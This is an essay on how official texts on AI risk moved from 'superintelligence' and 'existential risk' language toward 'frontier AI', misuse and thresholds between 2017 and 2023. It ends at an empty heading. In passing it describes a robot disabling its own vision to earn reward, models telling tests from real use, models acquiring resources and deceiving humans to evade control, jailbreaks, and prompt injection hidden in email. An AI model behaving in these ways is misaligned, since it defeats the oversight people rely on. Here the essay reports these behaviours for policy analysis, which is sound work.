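# From "superintelligence" to "frontier AI": how official texts on AI risk changed their wording between 2017 and 2023

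## What are the two vocabularies, and which texts are being compared?

Writing about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) uses two vocabularies. The older one covers superintelligence, self-improving machines, and risks to humanity's existence. Governments settled on the newer one in 2023. It covers frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models of the day), misuse, loss of control, and thresholds of computing power or tested ability above which rules apply. In 2025 and 2026 "superintelligence" returned to some official texts, though not always in its old sense.

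Two sentences show the contrast. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* are 23 short rules that came out of a conference in California in January 2017. The twenty-first requires planning and mitigation for "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, in proportion to their expected impact. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in England in November 2023, warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Both sentences use "catastrophic", but only the first uses "existential". The second also mentions whether the harm is intended, and it covers only the most capable models, while the first covers all AI systems. These two sentences are not enough to establish whether governments had different worries from the people at the conference or expressed the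 same worries in other words.

### Where the older words come from

The central idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom (2014) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence* and concludes from it that "major existential risks" would come with such an explosion.

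Good himself sounded more hopeful. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its famous passage mentions the problem of control in a single subordinate clause.

The argument also gives a reason to think that a machine of this kind could design a better one, but not that each round would go faster than the last. If improvements get harder to find, the process could slow down instead of exploding. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, fills this gap with a scenario in which a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, the smarter version does the same, each cycle takes less time than the one before, and the whole process is over in weeks or hours. This is recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system improves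 its own design and each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom presented it as one type of scenario and left room for a gradual transition.

The end point of the process is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every domain. Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that only beats everyone at chess falls far short. Experts did not expect superintelligence soon. In the surveys that Bostrom collected in 2014, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, where "human-level" meant able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of that. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and not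 necessarily representative.

The same book contains an earlier change of vocabulary, made for similar reasons. Writers such as Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil had popularised the word "singularity", but Bostrom dropped it because it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". He used "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" instead, as the more precise terms. "Superintelligence" was the sober alternative in 2014, but *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, now places it among the words that many people see as speculative or futuristic.

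"Existential risk" has a separate origin and a wider meaning. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war, however horrible, does not count, and neither does a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could recover from either.

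This definition doesn't mention machines or accidents. Bostrom listed ways the world might end suddenly, in rough order of how probable he thought they were, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. His example is a system that receives a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. An engineered virus in the hands of "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" came fifth. Misuse in biology, which governments put near the front of their concerns in 2023, had therefore been on the existential-risk list for two decades. Because the older vocabulary covered bad people as well as rogue machines, that distinction doesn't separate it from the newer one.

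### The newer words

In the 2023 vocabulary, a foundation model is a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to make a weapon or attack a network. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Thresholds come in two forms. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators measure it in operations (FLOP). A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a duty or safeguard applies, such as the ability to give substantial help in making a biological weapon.

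The newer words refer to different things from the older ones. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of machine and "existential risk" to a size of harm, while "misuse" refers to a cause and "threshold" to the point at which somebody has to act. A single sentence could use all four without contradiction. This matters for any clause-by-clause comparison, because a writer who swaps one vocabulary for the other is also answering a different question.

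*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between defining AI terms to build the technology, to study its effects and to regulate it. A good definition for one purpose can be a poor one for another. A researcher can work for years toward a loosely defined goal, but a regulator has to know, preferably in advance, whether a particular model falls under a rule.

### Asilomar principles 19 to 23

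The older vocabulary appears mostly in the last five Asilomar principles, under the heading "Longer-term Issues". The other 18 cover topics such as research funding, privacy, legal responsibility and autonomous weapons, and the ninth already contains the word "misuse".

| Principle | What it asks for | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities | It governs beliefs, so no AI system could set it off |
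| 20, Importance | Care and resources to match a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" | How much care, and at what stage of development |
| 21, Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact, above all for catastrophic or existential risks | How to estimate the impact, and who does it |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could bring rapid growth in quality or quantity | How fast "rapidly" is, and which measures |
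| 23, Common Good | Superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals, and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation | How to recognise a superintelligence, or a widely shared ideal |

Principle 22 comes closest to a working rule because it identifies a class of systems and sets a requirement for them. But whether a system belongs to that class depends on its designer's intent and on a forecast of what "could" happen, and there is no number or test for settling disagreements. The other four principles give an inspector even less to check. None of the five specifies who must act, and the only party they mention is "we".

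The verbs are stronger than this suggests. Only three of the 23 principles use "must", and two of those are 21 and 22 (the third protects people's liberty from the use of their personal data). The participants were evidently willing to speak firmly about existential risk and self-improving systems, but they did not say at what point these two requirements should start to apply.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles. Within weeks of their publication, he explained why in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). He accepted what principles 19 and 20 say about AI's potential, but objected that the list as a whole was ambiguous, that people disagree about what "human values" are, and that without openness about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems, the public would have to trust "technology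 elites" to resolve the ambiguities well. He also suggested that governments could detect advanced AI projects by their heavy use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity. These measurable signs resemble the compute thresholds that governments adopted six years later.

The principles are vague partly because of how they were written. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a draft list. Before the conference, it surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for every version, and the institute kept only principles that at least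 90% of participants supported.

A rule like that favours sentences that people can accept for different reasons. The best example is Principle 19, which says there is "no consensus" and advises only against assuming a limit on AI capabilities. Two people with nearly opposite priorities signed it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, endorsed it because he thought safety work, like cryptography, should plan for the worst case. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but said it bothered him. He read it as a hint that superhuman AI was close, which he thought was a distraction from job losses and from terrorists programming AI systems to kill.

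The 90% also refers only to the conference participants. The institute describes them as leaders from academia and industry, and its account mentions no government delegations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that all three of its founders gave talks or sat on panels and that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, sent representatives. It is therefore not very surprising that the final section uses Bostrom's vocabulary. Hibbard had attended the institute's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but was not invited to this one.

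Signing was open to outsiders. An early Gizmodo report counted nearly 2,300 signatories, including 880 AI or robotics researchers, and named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Ray Kurzweil. The Future of Life Institute gives two later totals on one page, 5,720 at the top and 3,542 further down (1,200 researchers and 2,342 others). The signatures show wide sympathy for the list, but not how many signatories cared about the last five principles in particular.

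### Types of official text

Official texts are documents issued by governments, parliaments or intergovernmental bodies. They differ greatly in what they commit anyone to and in how many people had to accept the wording.

Laws are binding and courts apply them, so drafters need terms that make clear which cases a law covers. As *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, courts in many countries read legal terms in their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. A negotiated declaration, such as Bletchley, is usually not binding, but every government that joins it must accept every sentence. An executive report needs clearance inside one administration. A parliamentary committee report carries the authority of the members who agreed to it, and the government can reject its recommendations. A speech needs the approval of the speaker and perhaps a few advisers.

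Wording tends to be most cautious where many parties must agree. If any of 28 governments can block a word, a contested term either disappears or gives way to something that each side can read in its own way. The Asilomar survey had a milder form of this pressure, since a principle could pass with up to a tenth of participants against it, but principle 19 shows that even this affected the wording. So the absence of "superintelligence" from a negotiated declaration is weak evidence that the governments were unconcerned about it, and a minister's use of the word in a speech is weak evidence that the government has a policy on it. A word is much stronger evidence when it appears in a text where somebody could have blocked it.

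Some official texts repeat the wording of unofficial ones, so the two groups overlap slightly. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), which reproduces the Asilomar list, is a legislative resolution that states an opinion and places no duty on anybody. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the resolution also quotes the one-sentence statement of 2023 that compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Through these quotations, the older vocabulary reached a legislature in the same year as the Bletchley summit.

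### The problem of unlike authors

The 2017 vocabulary comes mostly from a non-governmental text and the 2023 vocabulary from governments, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. Nobody at Asilomar had to enforce the principles, defend them before a parliament or negotiate them with a rival state, so researchers could choose their words more freely than ministries can. Part of the difference may therefore reflect who was writing rather than a change of mind.

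There is some evidence for this suspicion. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed the extinction statement that the California committee quoted. Outside government, people commonly spoke in plain terms about the end of humanity in 2023.

But authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute changed its own wording. In March 2023, months before Bletchley, it called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest language model. The comparison is imprecise, since "powerful" can mean several things, but GPT-4 existed and people could test it. None of the 2017 principles refers to a system that people could test. One plausible reason is that no comparable model existed then. In September 2025 the institute returned to the older word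 and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The institute apparently chose its wording according to what it wanted people to do.

It would be fairer to keep the author the same on the official side too, by comparing what governments wrote in 2023 with what they had written earlier. Some governments had already discussed superintelligence in print.

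## How did governments treat superintelligence between 2016 and 2022?

On 12 October 2016, about three months before the Asilomar conference, the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons each published a report on AI. Both reports acknowledged that machines might one day become more intelligent than people, but neither based any policy on that possibility. Over the next six years, most official texts did much the same or left the subject out. The exceptions came from California, China and eventually the British government.

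### Two reports on one day

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the last months of the Obama administration. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency had seats on the subcommittee that developed the report, which drew on five public workshops and 161 written responses.

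The paper defined "General AI" as a "notional future AI system" that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It summarised the argument for an intelligence explosion much as I. J. Good had made it. A footnote questioned whether such growth was likely or even possible, and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually past the human level. Still, the paper warned that if computers controlled many critical systems, people could end up without control of their destiny "at best and extinct at worst".

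"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a White House report published in 2016, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. According to the report, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. It added that harmful superintelligence deserved some attention as a matter of prudence, but should not be the main driver of policy.

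The government's approach was to monitor progress toward General AI. At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how a government could tell that it was approaching, and the researchers gave three kinds of answer. Some would look for a single system that handles broad, unstructured tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others would look for one method that replaces several separate ones. A third group named specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The report's example is a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, can learn much faster to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The council recommended that the subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch for them abroad, and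 that companies warn the government when one was near. These milestones resemble the capability thresholds of later years because they test ability, but reaching one would not have required a developer to do anything differently.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) covers the subject more briefly, in a single paragraph. The MPs noted a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. They quoted Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, who had warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". The committee did not say whether it agreed.

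The committee did have informed witnesses. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) from 24 May lists a joint submission by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. In its report, the committee cited Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute several times, on the fact that nobody really knew how a machine had beaten the best human Go player, on patient privacy, and on who should help to govern AI. It also mentioned the two institutes at Oxford and Cambridge as examples of Britain's intellectual leadership, so the phrase "existential risk" appeared in the report as part of the Cambridge centre's name.

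The four organisations had proposed a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF, and the MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The MPs listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the ethical issues that needed serious attention. They thought it was too soon for any sector-wide regulation.

Both reports did discuss how to keep AI systems under control, but as an engineering problem. The American report quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper Dario Amodei and colleagues had published that summer. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its own vision. The MPs mentioned work by Google DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning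 to avoid the interruptions. People who worried about superintelligence worked on the same problems, but the two reports discussed them alongside aircraft safety and software testing, so readers could take them seriously without believing in an intelligence explosion.

### The European Parliament and the US Congress in 2017

The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs removed its strongest warning about superintelligence before the full Parliament voted. In May 2016, the committee's draft *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". The committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*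 (2017), from January 2017, kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". The full Parliament retained this sentence in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017. The requests to the Commission, by contrast, came to give more weight to long-term risks. The draft had asked for research into the "real risks" of robotics and AI, with a way to verify results in the short term. The adopted text asks for research into "possible long-term risks" and adds that it is essential for humans to have control over intelligent machines at all times.

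Three senators introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) in the U.S. Senate in December 2017, but the bill died after it was referred to the commerce committee (LegiScan, 2017). Its definition of artificial general intelligence comes almost word for word from the White House report, including the phrase "notional future". The one change is that the bill requires behaviour at least as advanced as a person's across "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors", where the White House report referred to cognitive tasks. A system that outdid every scientist but lacked a person's emotional and social abilities would therefore fall outside the definition, even though it might be dangerous.

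None of the bill's provisions depended on whether general AI existed. The bill would have created a committee of 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on both general and narrow AI. The committee's assigned topics included investment, jobs, bias, privacy, rural communities and government efficiency, but not superintelligence or loss of control, although it could also study anything else it thought appropriate. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, a legal commentary on the site Mondaq, called the distinction between general and narrow AI "nice but unnecessary". It took the bill's description of general AI as "notional" to mean that general AI was "not happening any time soon".

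### From the House of Lords to the UK's national strategy

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The peers distinguished narrow from general AI but devoted nearly all of the report to narrow AI. The risks they discussed were legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. One of their five suggested principles for an AI code, that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings, does sound like the older vocabulary. But it applies to power that people choose to give AI and does not cover Bostrom's worry, a system that acquires such power against their wishes.

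California's legislature went furthest. In 2018 it passed a resolution endorsing all 23 Asilomar principles, including those on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, but the resolution created no duty, budget or agency.

The clearest example of such wording changing under pressure comes from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. It published a draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. The draft's passage on longer-term concerns gave artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that recursively improves itself without supervision as examples. The experts thought that such scenarios might be very improbable but that the harm could in theory be very great, so they concluded that it was worth spending resources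 to reduce the uncertainty. They also admitted that they had not agreed on the list of critical concerns that included this passage, and asked the public for comments.

The final version of the guidelines keeps the passage but removes the examples from the main text and no longer mentions self-improvement. A footnote reports that some people count general AI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence among the long-term concerns, while many others think them unrealistic. The main text refers only to concerns that one can "hypothesize", although it still asks for regular assessment because the impact could be high and the uncertainty is large. The recommendation is therefore weaker, and a reader who skips the footnote would not learn which concerns should be assessed. The guidelines were advice to the Commission, so neither version states the Commission's own policy.

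Forty-two countries adopted the OECD Principles on AI in May 2019. The principles contain nothing about general AI, superintelligence or extinction. They state that AI systems should remain safe under normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and other adverse conditions, so "misuse", a key word of 2023, was already in an intergovernmental text four years earlier. The most telling omission may be in the definition of an AI system, which describes it as working toward "human-defined objectives". That wording makes it difficult to express the older worry that a system might pursue something other than what people meant to ask for. The OECD has since dropped the phrase.

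Chinese texts from the same year allowed more for the possibility of superintelligence. The Beijing AI Principles, which a government-backed research academy issued in May 2019, encourage continuous research on the risks of general AI and superintelligence. The governance principles that a national expert committee issued in June are vaguer, referring to risks from "more advanced" AI.

In September 2021, the UK government endorsed the concern in its own name. Its *National AI Strategy* says it takes seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning general AI whose goals do not match what people want. The strategy promises to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across departments and to treat AI, including more general AI, as a top-level security issue. Departments across Whitehall had to clear the strategy, so its statement about AGI risk is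 good evidence of a considered view. The statement takes its terms from technical safety research and does not use "superintelligence" or "existential risk".

The endorsement did not settle British policy. In a July 2022 paper on AI regulation, the same government told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. A department could have reconciled the two documents, since a government can call for research into a danger that regulators don't yet have to police. But officials could also cite the 2022 paper to justify postponing the subject, or the earlier endorsement to justify taking it up.

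### Why officials set the subject aside

Across these texts, officials gave four reasons for moving on.

Governments often said the danger was far away. In the covering letter to the White House report, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the same National Science and Technology Council report cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half the experts gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, since their dates are only four years apart, although the survey set a lower bar for human-level AI and its samples were small. The council relied instead on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. But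 a footnote to that sentence gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years away.

The council cited good grounds for distrusting enthusiasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A review of 95 predictions found that most forecasters expected general AI within 20 years, regardless of when they made the prediction. Another review, of technology forecasts in general, found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. This poor record supports the monitoring that the council recommended, but it counts against a confident "not for 20 years" as well as a confident "soon".

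By 2021 it was also harder to justify inaction on the grounds that superintelligence was far off. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, write verse and answer questions without separate training for each task. Although it was not general AI, it came fairly close to two of the signs that researchers had described to the White House: a single method that covers many applications, and learning that carries over from one task to another. Even a distant prospect of superintelligence was not enough reason to wait, because how early to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, and nobody knew how long it would take to make a superintelligent system safe.

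Experts also disagreed, as the MPs and the EU group both pointed out. They disputed both when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. This gave officials a decent reason not to write binding rules, because a rule needs a trigger that both sides can recognise, but it did not justify treating the risk as zero. The EU experts saw this, so they called for regular assessment despite their disagreement. Disagreement may also be enough to explain the OECD's silence, since dozens of governments had to accept every line.

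Science fiction is the weakest of the four reasons. The White House report noted that the frightening scenario had long been the subject of science fiction stories, and contrasted it with the "more positive view" of many researchers. On the day the MPs' report came out, the committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars* (WiredGov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). She was right about the robots, but she went on to say that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact", according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. Whether novelists have used an idea has no bearing on whether it is true. The machines in films also tend to be malicious and to have bodies, while the problem-solving system in Bostrom's example has no malice, so pointing out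 that nobody had built a malicious robot did not answer him.

The case for dealing with present harms first was much stronger. ProPublica had published evidence that a commercial tool used by some American judges produced racially biased risk scores. Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Journalists in Britain were asking whether DeepMind had obtained patients' consent before it received their hospital records. These harms had identifiable victims and possible remedies in 2016, and superintelligence had neither. A minister with limited time and a small staff could reasonably start with present harms.

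The White House report went further, claiming that there was hardly any choice to make because the same policies served both purposes. If that is right, the argument is very strong, because an official who would do the same thing either way does not need to know how probable superintelligence is. Much of the report's programme fits the claim, since better testing, a mature field of safety engineering and closer monitoring of progress are worth having in either case.

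The claim fails for any policy that would be a nuisance if the fears were baseless and very valuable if they were not. Bill Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* proposed such a policy. It called for the same openness that he found lacking in the Asilomar principles, and for democratic control over the development of AI. The White House had recommended open data standards, and transparency for the systems that state and local governments buy with federal money. Hibbard thought these recommendations were weak because the White House had underestimated what AI would do. Even if he was wrong about the impact, the choice of whether to adopt his policy does depend on how seriously one takes superintelligence. To decide on such measures, officials have to make some estimate of the probability that the fears are justified, which reopens the dispute about dates and experts.

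The table lists the texts in order of date.

| Text | Type | Words used | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Executive report | "Super-intelligent General AI", "extinct" | Sets it aside, but advises monitoring |
| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Committee report | "General" artificial intelligence | Notes the debate and takes no side |
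| European Parliament, February 2017 | Non-binding resolution | AI that could "surpass human intellectual capacity" | Mentions it mildly and asks for research |
| U.S. Senate bill, December 2017 | Bill, never law | "Artificial general intelligence" | Defines it, silent on its dangers |
| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | Committee report | General AI | Sets it aside |
| California resolution, 2018 | Legislative resolution | The Asilomar wording | Endorses the concern, with no duties |
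| EU expert group, draft, December 2018 | Expert advice | Self-improving general AI | Calls it improbable but potentially grave |
| EU expert group, final text, April 2019 | Expert advice | "Long-term concerns", superintelligence in a footnote | Takes no side and asks for regular assessment |
| OECD Principles, May 2019 | Intergovernmental recommendation | "Misuse", safety risk | Silent |
| China's governance principles, June 2019 | Principles of a state expert committee | "More advanced" AI | Asks for research on the risks |
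| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Executive strategy | Non-aligned artificial general intelligence | Endorses the concern |

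## How did "frontier AI" become the official term in 2023?

In its 2021 strategy, the British government wrote about the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI. Two years later, it invited other governments to a summit on the risks of "frontier AI". Two research papers gave the phrase its new meaning in May and July 2023, and ministers were using it by August. People still disagree about whether the AI companies led ministers to adopt it.

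### An ordinary adjective

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched for "frontier AI" in the Oxford English Dictionary, the news archive Nexis and the academic database Scopus. She published the results in *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on her blog, Making Science Public. The dictionary had no entry for "frontier AI", only one for "frontier" as an adjective meaning pioneering or at the cutting edge. That entry's 1955 example is about guided missiles, and its 2018 example lists AI with blockchain and biometrics among technologies that could help with development and health.

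The first real uses of "frontier AI" in Nexis, among hundreds of articles about final and next frontiers, date from around 2018, and quite a few came from Chinese news sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted experts to tackle "key and frontier AI-related science issues". A month later, *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". A Scopus search found only nine articles. The earliest, written by Chinese authors in 2019, was about the ethics of AI in medicine. Another Chinese article from that year, on finance, counted expert systems as frontier technology, although programmers had been building them for decades.

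These writers used "frontier" to describe the research, so "frontier AI research" meant little more than "advanced work on AI". None of them was referring to a class of dangerous models. There may be so many Chinese examples partly because the usual Chinese word for "cutting-edge" is often translated as "frontier". Nerlich wrote that the subject needed more research, and a news archive doesn't record what people inside AI companies were saying to one another. But her search does show that the phrase was in use before 2023.

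British officials at first preferred the term "foundation model." In December 2022 the AI Council, which advised the government, urged it to work out quickly what foundation models meant for policy. The following spring the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. According to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), the money was for "sovereign" national capabilities and for better public services, with pilots due within six months. The announcement mentioned AI safety but mostly described an industrial policy.

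### The two papers that supplied the concept

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) loosely defined the "frontier" as models that are close to, or beyond, the average ability of the most capable existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. More capable models can do more kinds of harm, and researchers understand unfamiliar ones less well. The definition identifies where to look for danger, but a model can meet it without being dangerous.

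A separate list set out nine dangerous capabilities for developers to test. Some would help a criminal or terrorist, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving usable instructions for a bioweapon. Others would help a system escape human control. For example, a model could tell whether people were testing it or using it for real, or it could earn money, rent computers and run many other AI systems on them. The list also includes "AI development", the ability to build new AI systems from scratch or to greatly speed up the people who do. This is close to recursive self-improvement, but without the claim that each round makes the next one easier. An evaluator can test for it today, whereas Asilomar principle 22 depends on a forecast.

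Shevlane and colleagues defined an "extreme" risk as one that could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to society, such as people and governments losing power on a wide scale. This threshold is far below extinction. They also proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its goals go wrong. An official who follows this rule doesn't have to settle whether machines will ever turn against people, which earlier committees had been unable to resolve. The question matters again when a developer wants to release such a model, because Shevlane and colleagues then ask for very strong assurance that it will behave as intended.

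*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published on 6 July, turned the idea into a proposal for governments. Seven people worked on both papers. The second defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to put public safety at severe risk. Its examples are helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control, the central concern of the older literature, is listed here alongside threats familiar to security officials.

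The word "could" brings a model under the definition before anyone has found a dangerous capability in it. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The term "foundation models" excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for poisons. Anyone who builds such a program on purpose knows what it is for, so ordinary law can deal with them more easily.

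The case for special rules rests on three problems.

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to arrive suddenly. Other researchers dispute that these jumps are real, as the authors acknowledged. Their argument can survive without the jumps, because users keep finding new abilities after release. Telling a model to think step by step makes it better at solving problems, and so does giving it a calculator or a search engine.
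- **Misuse after deployment.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, which an AI assistant then obeys. Nor can a developer simply remove the harmful abilities, since the skill that helps a company write its newsletter also helps a propagandist.
- **Proliferation.** Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it costs far less, so many more people can misuse such a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. Within about a week, users had posted it on several websites.

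Together, these mean that a company could release a model without knowing what it can do, the safeguards could fail, and by the time anyone noticed, it could be too late to recall the copies. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, would come too late and apply to the wrong people. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to begin while a model is still in development. The scenario is plausible, but it was hypothetical in July 2023, since they knew of no general model with capabilities that dangerous.

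Their proposals begin with safety standards written jointly by experts, companies and civil society. Regulators would monitor developers through registration, reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, then introduce fines, and finally require licences to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. Developers would assess risks, let outsiders test their models, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and keep monitoring models after release. A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. An assistant that could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and order its manufacture, should never be released, and its developer should consider deleting it.

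### OpenAI in both vocabularies

About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's leaders had made a rather similar proposal using the older terms. In *Governance of superintelligence*, posted on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This body would focus on existential risk, and it would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

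The July paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote and OpenAI published on its website, proposes much the same tools as the May post, but for a different danger. The May post is about machines that did not exist and a threat to everyone alive, and it calls for a worldwide authority. Anderljung and colleagues wrote about the next generation of models and public safety, which an existing national government could start to address right away. They noted that much of their discussion applied most directly to the United States.

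OpenAI kept using "superintelligence" as it adopted "frontier AI". On 5 July, the day before the paper came out, it announced a research team for controlling superintelligence and warned that such a system could lead to human extinction. The writers were also different people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever ran the company, while its co-authors on the paper worked on policy and drafted it with academics, lawyers and think-tank researchers. OpenAI's people most likely chose words to suit their readers, who for the July paper were officials.

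Both texts proposed fairly light rules for the products that OpenAI was already selling. The May post would have exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits. Anderljung and colleagues thought that several of their safety standards would also suit existing models, but they reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and warned that it could place an excessive burden on existing models.

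### From July to the summit

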